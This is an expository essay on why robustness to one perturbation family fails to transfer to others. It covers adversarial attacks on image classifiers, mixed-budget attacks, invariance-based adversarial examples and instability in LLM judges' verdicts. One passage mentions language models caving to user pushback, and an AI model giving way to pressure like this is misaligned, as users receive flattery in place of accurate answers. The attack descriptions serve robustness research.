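# Why robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others

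## Perturbations, families and what a claim of robustness says

Robustness is a system's tendency to keep working, or to keep giving the same answers, when its input or surroundings change. Engineers, biologists, philosophers of science and people who build machine learning systems all use the word. A system can be robust to one kind of change and fail badly under another, even when a person can hardly tell the two kinds apart.

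An image classifier trained on one kind of noise can fail on another. A classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Its makers train it by feeding it many labeled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It then did no better than guessing on pictures with uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The team's informal comparisons suggest that people cope about equally well with both.

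This is puzzling only if we assume that "copes with noise" describes a single ability. We need a few definitions to see why it might not.

### Four places to fill in

A perturbation is a change made to an input, a prompt or a starting condition to see whether the output changes. A perturbation family is the set of perturbations that one recipe produces, usually at adjustable strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a well-known set of test pictures this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen corruptions (degradations such as blur, snow or compression that no adversary has designed), each at five levels of severity. The levels are not comparable across corruptions. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so level three fog and level three brightness don't do the same amount of damage.

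Perturbations belong to the same family if they are made by the same recipe. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise are therefore two families, even though both make pictures look speckled and people call both "noise" because of how they look.

Invariance means giving the same output before and after every perturbation in a stated family, which real systems almost never do. Robustness is a looser and more useful notion. It means keeping accuracy or verdicts nearly unchanged under a stated family of perturbations at a stated strength. Accuracy compares the output with the right answer, while stability of verdicts compares it with the output before the perturbation. A program that labels every picture "dog" has perfectly stable verdicts but is useless. Testers can measure both accuracy and stability for pictures, but moral questions usually have no agreed answers, so testers can often measure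 only stability.

A claim of robustness has no meaning until someone specifies what is robust, in which property, and to which perturbations. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define robustness with square brackets around the system, the property, the set of perturbations and the standard of invariance, as blanks to fill in. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, adapted that definition and gave "Are bacteria robust?" as an example of a question nobody can answer as it stands. The answer depends on the species and its environment, on whether its growth or its movement should hold up, and on whether it faces heat or hunger.

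For present purposes the four places are the system, the output measured, the family and the strength. Write

$$R(S, O, F, s)$$

for "system $S$ keeps output $O$ nearly unchanged under family $F$ up to strength $s$". The word "nearly" needs a number as well. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, give it a place of its own. Let $T$ be the thing that should stay stable (they call it the target), let $M$ be the thing someone alters (the modifier), and let $D$ be the range of alterations under consideration (the domain). Then $T$ is robust when

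$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

where $T_m$ is the target after someone has set $M$ to $m$, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. A program that supports doctors' decisions needs a small $\alpha$; one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers can live with a bigger one. In the four-place form the tolerance travels with $O$, since choosing what to measure includes choosing how much movement to put up with.

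Changing any of the four places produces a different claim, which may be false even when the first is true. Alderson and Doyle call this "robust yet fragile", and one of their cases is the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer. The backup provided robustness to one family of failures, broken hardware, but not to another, software faults. On the rocket's first flight, the same software fault crashed the backup and then, moments later, the main computer.

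Transfer of robustness means that robustness gained or observed on one family also holds on another, so $R(S, O, F, s)$ and $R(S, O, G, t)$ are both true. The second does not follow from the first by definition. Inferring it is sometimes sound, but requires a reason from outside the definition.

People often call a system robust without saying what stays stable or under which changes, and laws sometimes do the same. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) complain in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for deciding whether a system has it. They ask for two specifications, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is easy to neglect. In a video filter for children, showing a harmful clip is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the share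 of shown clips that are harmless has to hold steady. A tester who tracked only overall accuracy could miss a drop in that share.

### Average case and worst case

Even with all four places filled, there are two ways to score a system on a family. One is to draw perturbations at random and count how often the system gets the right answer. The other is to count an input as a success only if the system survives every perturbation in the family. For a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and perturbations $p$ from a family $F$ at strength up to $s$, the two scores are

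$$A_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{x,\,p}\,[\,f(p(x)) = y\,]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,f(p(x)) = y \text{ for every } p \text{ in } F_s\,].$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich use this distinction to separate robustness to corruptions, which concerns average-case performance, from robustness to an adversary who tailors a small change to the classifier.

The two scores can differ by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose each picture has a thousand permitted alterations and the classifier fails on exactly one of them. Its average-case accuracy is 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. Which score better describes the classifier depends on whether anyone is looking for the alteration that makes it fail. A fraudster might be, whereas the effects of fog are not chosen to cause errors.

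Other scores fall between the worst case and the average. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, report the standard complaints that the worst case focuses too much on rare failures and the average case is "not robust enough". They raise the loss under each perturbation (a number for how wrong the output is) to a power $q$, average over the perturbations, and take the $q$-th root. At $q = 1$ this is the plain average. As $q$ grows, larger losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead ignore failures on a small fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations around each input. With $\rho$ at 1%, the classifier that fails one time in a thousand gets a perfect score, compared with zero under the worst-case score.

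A worst-case guarantee is the strongest kind of assurance, but only within the family of perturbations it covers. A guarantee against every tiny change to the pixels doesn't cover fog, because fog isn't in that family. The perturbations also need a limit on their strength. Rice and colleagues point out that if the perturbation is Gaussian noise with no cap on its size, some possible draw lies arbitrarily far from the original picture, so the worst case is meaningless. In practice, testers usually report the worst perturbation they managed to find, which is why, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note, many defenses against adversarial changes soon failed against new attacks.

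### Flip rates and the noise floor

Much of the evidence on verdicts comes from language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A user prompts it with written instructions and material, and it produces a reply piece by piece. Changing the prompt can change the reply without changing the model.

The usual score for such a system is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a verdict changes after a perturbation. A flip rate is hard to interpret alone because a language model may give different verdicts on the same prompt. This is partly by design, since most systems choose among likely continuations at random. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness, and setting it to zero should remove the randomness but often doesn't. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave identical inputs to four language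 models acting as judges of other models' answers, at temperature zero. When the judges compared pairs of answers, their verdicts differed between runs at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The rate at which a system disagrees with itself on identical inputs is its noise floor.

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 dilemmas, then rewords them all and asks again, and 70 verdicts change, a flip rate of 7%. She also runs the original dilemmas twice, unchanged, and 80 verdicts differ between the two runs. The 7% is then no evidence that wording matters, because 8% of verdicts change even when the wording stays the same. Rewording doesn't seem to make the verdicts steadier either, since chance alone easily produces a gap of ten cases with numbers this size. If the noise floor had been 0.5% instead of 8%, the same 70 flips would have been strong evidence that wording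 matters.

Something close to this happens in real data. On one task in *Jagged Judges* (2026), averaged over nine language models, verdicts changed 7.6% of the time when the experimenters swapped the order of two opposing arguments, and 8.0% of the time when they changed nothing. But the 8.0% counts any change across ten identical runs, which offer more chances for a change than one swap does. One of Ayyagari's pilot studies, with fifty items and ten runs each, shows how much this matters. The judge's verdict changed at least once on 20% of the items, but two runs picked at random disagreed on only 6.4%. A flip rate and a noise floor are therefore comparable only if the tester counts them the same way.

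A flip rate at the noise floor also doesn't show that a rewording had no effect. Suppose the model always gives the same verdict on 840 of the 1,000 dilemmas and chooses between two verdicts with equal probability on the other 160. Repeating the questions will change about 80 verdicts, so the noise floor is 8%. Now suppose a rewording makes all 160 come out "guilty". About half of them were "guilty" already, so again about 80 verdicts change and the flip rate is still 8%. The effect shows up in the direction of the flips, which go both ways on the repeats but only toward "guilty" after the rewording.

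### Changes that ought to change the answer

A flip, which has so far counted as a fault, is often correct. A good classifier should still return 6 when a handwritten 6 is turned by ten degrees, but it should return 9 when the 6 is turned by 180 degrees. Both turns follow the same recipe at different strengths, but the larger one alters what the picture shows. A warranted change is a change of verdict that the perturbation justifies by altering something relevant, and perfect stability is a defect wherever such changes are possible.

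The line is harder to draw with dilemmas. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) separate edits that preserve a dilemma, such as a change in the weather or in who narrates, from edits that add something to it. In one addition, the narrator confesses, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". The confession is plausibly both new evidence about the narrator's character and a more contrite way of telling the same story, and the researchers acknowledge that a flipped verdict here could be sensible updating or susceptibility to rhetoric. They also vary the protocol, which is how someone puts the question or collects the answer, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Protocol changes leave the case itself as it was, so the flips they produce are much harder to excuse.

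A single flip rate adds together different kinds of flips. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that tests in which a user pushes back on a model's answer count one flip whether the model corrects a mistake or caves in to pressure. The remedy is to sort the flips before counting them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this for models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely under a written policy. Between 53% and 72% of the flips, depending on the model, came on ambiguous cases or after rewordings of the policy that were only nearly equivalent. Another 18% to 43% came on clear cases after rewordings certified as equivalent, and these count most heavily against a judge. Sorting requires deciding beforehand which changes are relevant, and in ethics that decision may itself be part of the dispute.

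### The claim that moral reflection converges

The same vocabulary fits the claim that moral reflection converges, meaning that moral deliberation begun from somewhat different conditions ends in the same or similar conclusions. The conditions might include a person's initial intuitions, the arguments she meets first, how someone describes the cases to her, or the people she thinks with. If the claim is false, the conclusions people reach after thinking hard depend partly on the conditions they happened to start from.

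To test this, we can choose a reasoner and a question, let the deliberation run, and record the conclusion. We then alter something at the start, run it again, and compare the conclusions. In the four-place form, $S$ is the process of reflection, $O$ is its conclusion, $F$ is the family of alterations to the starting conditions, and $s$ is how large they are. As before, we need a tolerance for what counts as a "similar" conclusion. The claim should also specify whether it is average-case, meaning that most starting points lead to roughly the same conclusion, or worst-case, meaning that every starting point in the range does. Finally, the test needs a noise floor, which is hard to measure in people because nobody can return a person to the start with no memory of the first attempt.

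Convergence requires the conclusions to be closer together than the starting views were. Similar conclusions alone are not enough, because someone who never reflects can reach them too. If she is given two slightly different starting views and keeps each one unexamined, her two conclusions will also be slightly different.

The choice of alterations matters too, because the convenient ones are small and easy to make, such as rewording the case, swapping two arguments or changing a name. Suppose a tester tries a thousand rewordings and reflection ends in the same conclusion every time. That is real evidence of stability, but only under rewording. The people whose disagreement makes convergence interesting mostly differ in upbringing, in which moral intuitions strike them as obvious, and in whom they trust. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that language models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas flipped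 about three times as often after a shift in point of view as after trivial edits. This is at least a warning, although a quick verdict from a model is very different from sustained reflection. To extend the result from rewordings to a reasoner who began with different intuitions, the tester needs some reason to think that the two alterations affect deliberation in similar ways.

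## Theory: why stability under one change does not imply stability under another

One good reason to expect stability to carry over is that the untested changes are made out of the tested ones. Suppose a classifier gives every picture the same label before and after a quarter turn. It must then give the same label after a half turn, since a half turn is just two quarter turns. In symbols, if $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ and $f(h(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, then

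$$f(g(h(x))) = f(h(x)) = f(x).$$

The same reasoning works for longer chains, so invariance to a few transformations implies invariance to everything they generate, meaning every transformation made by applying them in sequence. For example, the six basic moves of a Rubik's cube generate about $4 \times 10^{19}$ rearrangements, so six checks are enough to establish invariance to all of them. Finzi, Welling and Wilson (2021), in *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups*, proved for a broad class of symmetries that checking the generators is both necessary and sufficient.

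But composition extends invariance only to the transformations in the generated set. To see why, we can sort all possible pictures into bins, so that two pictures share a bin if some number of quarter turns leads from one to the other. Invariance to quarter turns requires the same label for every picture in a bin, but it doesn't constrain how labels compare across bins. Turning a picture by 45 degrees or flipping it left to right usually moves it to a different bin, so a classifier that is invariant to quarter turns can still change its answer under either transformation.

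Li and Cheng (2026) make two points about rotation tests in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*. No sequence of rotations produces a reflection, so testers have to try reflections separately. Testing a finite list of angles also doesn't certify the angles in between without a further assumption. For example, if a classifier's score moves by at most 0.01 per degree, and at every whole degree the score is at least 0.02 away from the point where the label changes, then no angle in between can change the label. This conclusion depends on the limit on how fast the score moves, which the tests alone can't establish.

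Real tests also rarely meet the conditions of the composition argument, which holds only if the classifier is exactly invariant at every input, including already altered ones. If a tester gives 10,000 upright photographs a quarter turn and no label changes, this doesn't show that the labels would stay the same under a half turn, because the second quarter turn starts from a sideways photograph and the tester tried none. Invariance must be exact because if each turn changes the label on 2% of pictures, ten turns can change it on up to 20%. But exact invariance would sometimes be a mistake. A classifier exactly invariant to ten-degree turns would have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because eighteen such turns rotate one into the other.

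Still, composition can help in practice. Li and Cheng trained networks to recognize three-dimensional objects, adding views of each object turned about the x and y axes but none turned about the z axis. Replacing half turns with quarter turns in the added views raised accuracy on objects turned about z by 8.97 percentage points. Adding a z view raised it by only another 0.51 points. A plausible reason is that a quarter turn about x, then one about y, then the reverse of the first turn, amounts to a quarter turn about z, whereas half turns combine only into half turns. The networks weren't exactly invariant to any of these turns, so this doesn't guarantee accuracy on turns about z, but we know how those turns relate to the ones used in training.

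Most pairs of perturbation families have no such relation. For example, replacing words with synonyms never produces a typing error, however many words are replaced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of language models, notes that a model robust to word-level substitutions can remain vulnerable to paraphrases and single-character changes.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

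The lack of a guarantee is a fairly weak result, because robustness might still usually carry over. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved the stronger result that on some tasks, robustness to one family of perturbations rules out robustness to another. They call such a pair of families mutually exclusive perturbations. When there are two equally common labels, this means that no classifier can get its worst-case error, averaged over the two families, below 50%, which is the error of a classifier that always returns the same label.

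Their task comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. A fair coin picks a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier doesn't see the label. It sees $d+1$ numbers, called features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

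The strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted toward the label by a small amount $\eta$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how informative the weak features are together.

Suppose $d = 100$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 58% of the time. But the sum of all 100 weak features has mean $20y$ and standard deviation 10, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

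Now suppose an adversary can alter the features, using one of two families of changes. In the first, he can change every feature, each by at most 0.4 (an $\ell_\infty$ limit). In the second, he can change any features, but the sizes of the changes can add up to no more than 2 (an $\ell_1$ limit).

A shift of 0.4 is small next to the random spread of a weak feature, so nobody would notice it in any one of them. But shifting every weak feature by that much moves each mean from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$, and the mean of their sum from $20y$ to $-20y$. The accuracy of the classifier that sums them drops from 97.7% to 2.3%. A change that totals 2 across all the weak features only moves the mean of the sum from $20y$ to $18y$, which lowers accuracy to 96.4%.

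The classifier that uses the strong feature behaves the opposite way. A shift of 0.4 turns a 1 into 0.6, which has the same sign, so accuracy stays at 95%. A total change of 2, applied entirely to the strong feature, turns $+1$ into $-1$. Accuracy falls to 5% if the adversary always does this, and to zero if the adversary does it only when the strong feature is correct.

The summing classifier has errors of 97.7% and 3.6%, which average 50.7%. The strong-feature classifier has errors of 5% and 100%, which average 52.5%. On average, both do slightly worse than always returning the same label.

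Even a classifier that uses all the features can't do better, because Theorem 1 shows that every classifier on this task has an average error of at least 50% for budgets of $2\eta$ per feature and 2 in total. The proof considers an input whose strong feature points to $+1$ while its weak features lean toward $-1$. This input could be a $+1$ example whose weak features the adversary has shifted, or a $-1$ example whose strong feature the adversary has flipped. Both changes produce exactly the same distribution of feature values, so no classifier can tell which one happened.

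Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on inputs like this, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers $+1$ when the strong feature points to $-1$ and the weak ones lean toward $+1$. Then

$$\text{accuracy when the weak features shift} = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}),$$

$$\text{accuracy when the strong feature flips} = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}).$$

These add up to 1 for any classifier, so any accuracy it gains against one change islost against the other. The budgets allow other changes too, so an adversary free to choose among them can do at least as much damage.

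The table applies this to the worked example. Its last row adds the best possible classifier for unaltered inputs, which weights each feature by how informative it is about the label.

| Classifier | No change | Weak features shifted by 0.4 | Strong feature flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Weighted combination | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% |

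The name "strong feature" is therefore a bit misleading, because such a feature withstands small changes to the whole input but is vulnerable to a large change in one part of it.

The result also depends on the budgets. If the permitted shift is reduced from 0.4 to 0.1, the summing classifier keeps 84% accuracy against it and still has 96% against a total change of 2, for an average error of about 10%. Two families of perturbation are therefore mutually exclusive only at stated strengths. Later papers use the term more loosely. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it whenever improving robustness to one attack inevitably worsens robustness to the other, which can happen when the average error is well below 50%.

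### Hiding the strong feature

Theorem 2 replaces the concentrated changes with small shifts and rotations of a picture, which move features without altering their values. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and model a shift or rotation as moving the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N$ is $7 \times 7 = 49$. For this theorem, the strong feature is also slightly noisy, with mean $y$ and standard deviation $1/\alpha$.

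A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring all $N$ positions and adding up the remaining features. But those features are all weak, and a small change to every one of them defeats the classifier. To resist that change, it must find and use the strong feature.

Searching all 49 positions for the strong feature is unreliable because the weak features vary a lot. With 200 weak features and $\alpha = 2$, about five of the 48 near the strong feature will, by chance, have values between $-1.25$ and $-0.75$, even when the label is $+1$. The adversary can move the strong feature away and put one of these in its place. The result looks very much like an example whose strong feature points to $-1$.

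The disguise isn't quite perfect, so the lower bound on the average error is $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, slightly below one half. The second term shrinks as the number of positions, $N$, grows. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for 49 positions. One classifier has less than 10% error against the pixel changes, and another has less than 10% error against the shifts, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error across the two.

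The theorem supports only limited conclusions about real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data, and need not be evidence that such failures are inevitable in practice. Their task has only two sources of information, and each perturbation budget is big enough to reverse one of them. A photograph of a dog has more, including ears, legs, fur and an outline, and moving it three pixels while adding faint noise does not make it look like a truck.

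People can handle many distortions at once, such as when they recognize a dog at an odd angle, in the rain, through a dirty window. If a person can label the altered pictures correctly under both families of perturbation, then robustness to both is possible for those pictures, and a network that trades one for the other does so because of what it has learned. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that networks learn superficial statistics resembling those of the artificial task. Better training can also narrow the trade-off. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) raised accuracy against three families at once from 40.6% to 47.0% on a standard set of small photographs.

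The theorems do rule out any general argument that robustness to one family of perturbations implies robustness to another. Such an argument would have to hold on this task, where it fails for every classifier.

### Mixing two kinds of change

A system that survives each of two families of perturbations separately may still fail when an adversary combines them. Tramèr and Boneh study an adversary who uses a share $\beta$ of one perturbation budget and a share $1-\beta$ of the other. This adversary may do more damage than one who puts everything into the more harmful of the two.

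For some pairs of perturbation families, a classifier that is robust to each family separately is also robust to mixtures of the two. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks the sign. If both families add limited amounts to the features, the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

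Moving a feature is different from adding to it, though. By Theorem 4, mixing pixel changes with shifts and rotations is strictly worse for a linear classifier than either family alone, provided the classifier gives the strong feature the most weight and every other feature some. The proof constructs an input that survives each family but not the mixture. Say the classifier's score on this input is 1.1, where a positive score means a correct answer, in units such that the whole pixel budget lowers a score by 1. Pixel changes alone leave 0.1. Suppose the most harmful shift swaps the strong feature with its nearest neighbor, and that this also lowers the score by 1, again leaving 0.1. The answer is correct both times. But the swap needs only 2 of the 49 positions, or 4% of the shift budget, so the adversary still has 96% of his pixel budget:

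$$1.1 - 1 - 0.96 = -0.86.$$

Some of this effect comes from how the budget is measured, since one shift does all its damage with 4% of it. But mixtures can defeat every classifier even when both families only add to the features. Another result in the same paper uses slightly different settings, with a limit of $1.5\eta$ per feature in one family and a total of 3 in the other. A nonlinear classifier that caps how much the strong feature can count has an error of at most 35% against whichever family is worse for each input. An adversary with a single budget can reverse one source of information, but one who uses part of each budget can erase both. Two-thirds of the first budget moves the center of every weak feature to zero, and one-third of the second moves the strong feature to zero (from 1, in the cleanest case). The features then carry no information about the label, so every classifier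 is reduced to guessing.

Trained networks can fail in the same way. Tramèr and Boneh trained a handwritten-digit classifier against both pixel changes and shifts. It classified 83.8% of digits correctly when the adversary could use only one of the two on each digit, and 62.6% when the adversary could mix them. Testing every mixture quickly becomes impractical. Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, even without varying the proportions or combining three at a time.

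### Stability where there should be change

A system can also fail by giving the same answer when the right answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an input that exposes this failure an invariance-based adversarial example. To find some, they built an image classifier that converts a picture into a list of numbers, only some of which affect the label, and can convert any such list back into a picture. They combined the numbers that affect the label from one picture with the remaining numbers from a second, then converted the combined list back into a picture. The resulting images mostly looked like the second picture, but the network's output for them was exactly its output for the first.

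One explanation is that the usual training objective rewards a correct label no matter which part of the picture it came from. In one experiment, researchers added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the label. A standard network misclassified none of the training pictures but 73.8% of test pictures without the pixel. A network that relied on that pixel alone would appear robust to blurring, bending or even replacing the digit, as long as the pixel stayed the same.

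Training for robustness often makes this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes are more prone to these errors than classifiers with no defense. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examine a digit classifier that is mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test pictures when each pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is valid, but changes of that size can turn some digits into other digits.

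Tramèr and colleagues used a computer to generate 100 altered digits within that limit and asked people to label them. The classifier's answer matched the original label on 96% of them, so it would do well on a test that measured only stability, but it matched the label people now gave on only 63%. They also altered 50 digits by hand, and on these the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

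The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters a picture's meaning. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns picture $x$ into something else. There are usually much larger changes that leave its meaning alone. Training for robustness up to a limit below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ leaves the classifier exposed to those larger harmless changes, while training with a limit above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ teaches it to disregard changes that matter. A measure of distance that always ranked harmless changes as smaller than meaningful ones would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because we could then label any new picture by finding the nearest labeled one.

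*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that tests robot control programs under 42 kinds of change, describes programs that kept making the original grasping motion after experimenters replaced or removed the target object. Their movements also stayed nearly the same when meaningless text replaced the instructions. The paper notes that these results don't establish memorization as the cause. Such a program would get an excellent score on a rewording test, because its movements barely depend on the words.

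### When the output goes back in

A classifier produces one output for each input, but other processes feed each output back in as the next input, as when someone revises a draft and then revises the revision. In these processes, a small initial difference can shrink or grow at every step, and whether it shrinks or grows can depend on the kind of difference.

The simplest example has two numbers and one rule:

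$$(x, y) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.5x,\; 1.5y).$$

If two runs start 0.01 apart in $x$, the gap halves at every step and after ten steps is $0.01 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00001. If they start 0.01 apart in $y$ instead, the gap grows by half at every step and after ten steps is $0.01 \times 1.5^{10}$, or about 0.58. The process and the size of the initial change are the same in both tests, but a tester who changed only $x$ would report that small differences shrink, while one who changed only $y$ would report that they grow.

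Mathematicians call $x$ a contracting direction and $y$ an expanding one. In the general linear case, each step multiplies a gap along certain directions by fixed factors. A direction contracts if the size of its factor is below 1 and expands if it is above 1. Because the effects of separate nudges add in a linear process, one test along each direction is enough to determine the effect of every possible nudge. This is the counterpart of checking only the generators. For a nonlinear process, this method works only approximately, and only for small nudges near the starting point.

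A nudge in a random direction would almost certainly expose the expansion, because almost every direction has some $y$ component. With a nudge of 0.01, the final gap stays below 0.01 only if the direction lies within about one degree of the $x$ axis, which happens about once in ninety tries. A structured family of changes may alter only $x$, in which case every test will end in agreement, no matter how many are run. If $x$ were the wording of a moral question and $y$ the intuitions someone starts with, rewording the question alone would never reveal the divergence.

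Random nudges can also miss an instability if the test is too short. Suppose there are a thousand directions, of which one expands by the same factor of 1.5 at each step while the rest halve. A random nudge of 0.01 typically puts only about 0.0003 of its length into the expanding direction. After five steps the total gap is about 0.0024, a quarter of its initial size. After ten steps it is 0.018, and after twenty it is about 1. A tester who stopped at step five would wrongly conclude that the process was converging, even though the nudges were well chosen.

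Two directions are also rarely completely separate. Suppose that each step adds 1% of $x$ to the new value of $y$. A nudge of 0.01 in $x$ then produces a gap in $y$, the expanding direction, of 0.006 after ten steps and 0.33 after twenty. Under a structured family, the expansion therefore stays hidden permanently only if none of the change reaches the expanding direction. Otherwise it is hidden only for a while, which helps a tester who can run the process for a long time.

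Real processes also don't usually grow without limit. If the rule for $y$ is instead $y \to 1.5y - 0.5y^3$, $y$ behaves almost exactly as before near zero but now settles at $1$ or $-1$. Runs that begin at 0.50 and 0.51 both end at 1, while runs that begin at 0.01 and $-0.01$ end at opposite values within fifteen steps. Even a test in the right direction can therefore miss the problem if every run begins far from the dividing line at $y = 0$.

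The timing of a change can also matter, because the process may be in a different state early on than it is later. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares changes made before a robot starts with similar ones made while it is working. When the experimenters moved the place where the robot had to put an object, one control program succeeded 56.7% of the time if they moved it beforehand and 29.2% if they moved it midway. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came midway.

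## Training on one image distortion and testing on others

The most direct test of transfer is to train a system on one family of perturbations and test it on another. Geirhos and colleagues did this for image distortions in 2018. One of their many results was that systems trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise.

They used ResNet-50, a standard design for image classifiers, and photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. ImageNet has a thousand labels, including over a hundred breeds of dog, so the team grouped some of the labels into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. They trained one network on ordinary color pictures and eight others on a single distortion each, such as low contrast, blur, rotation or one of the two kinds of noise. Every network started from random settings, so it learned only from its own training set.

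The team also tested people in twelve experiments totaling 82,880 trials. An observer saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern meant to stop further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category.

Each network beat the observers by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, so this design can cope with badly degraded pictures. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. Every network scored close to chance on any kind of noise it had not trained on.

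The human comparison has some gaps. Each experiment had three to six observers, and none of the experiments used salt-and-pepper noise. People have also spent their lives looking at things through rain and snow. But they have had no practice with many of the exact manipulations in the study, and they still did better on nearly all of them than three well-known networks trained on ordinary pictures. Good performance on unfamiliar distortions is therefore possible.

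### Adding more distortions to the training

Networks might need to train on more than one distortion to become robust to others. Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks on an equal mix of uniform noise and one other distortion. Accuracy rose on the distortions in the mix and on a few outside it. However, these networks made 200 passes through the training pictures, twice as many as the single-distortion networks. A network given 200 passes on uniform noise alone also improved, so the team concluded that much of the gain may have come from longer training.

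The last two networks trained on everything except one kind of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image in their training, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70%, so the broader training produced at most about an eighth of the improvement over guessing that training on the noise itself does.

This failure is striking because the test images differed so little from the training images. Both noise distortions begin by converting the image to grayscale and reducing its contrast to 30%. The networks had been trained on grayscale images, low-contrast images and the other kind of noise, so only the noise pattern was new to them.

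### Matching the strengths

Geirhos's distortions were random. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about alterations designed to cause mistakes. They used adversarial training. In this method, a program alters each training picture within a fixed limit to cause as much error as possible, and the network learns from the altered pictures.

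They tested five types of alteration on 100 ImageNet classes. Three change pixel values directly and limit the size of each change ($\ell_\infty$), the sum of those sizes ($\ell_1$) or the square root of the sum of their squares ($\ell_2$). The fourth changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, shifts pixels around smoothly, like stretching a picture printed on rubber. Each type came in six or seven strengths, each double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained networks against each type at a range of strengths and ran all the attacks on every network.

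Testing at a single strength can mislead because each kind of distortion has its own scale. An $\ell_\infty$ strength of 4 is a change in brightness, while an elastic strength of 4 is a distance in pixels. An elastic attack that is too weak fools almost no network, so robustness seems to transfer from every kind of training, while one that is too strong fools almost all of them, so robustness never seems to transfer. In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained against $\ell_2$ changes appeared to resist elastic deformation well at small strengths, but tests at large strengths showed that the robustness had not transferred.

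Kang and colleagues therefore chose each range by the attack's effects. At the bottom of the range, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on unaltered pictures. At the top, the attack should substantially reduce accuracy even for a network trained against it, or make the pictures confusing to people. When the team deliberately used mismatched ranges, the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

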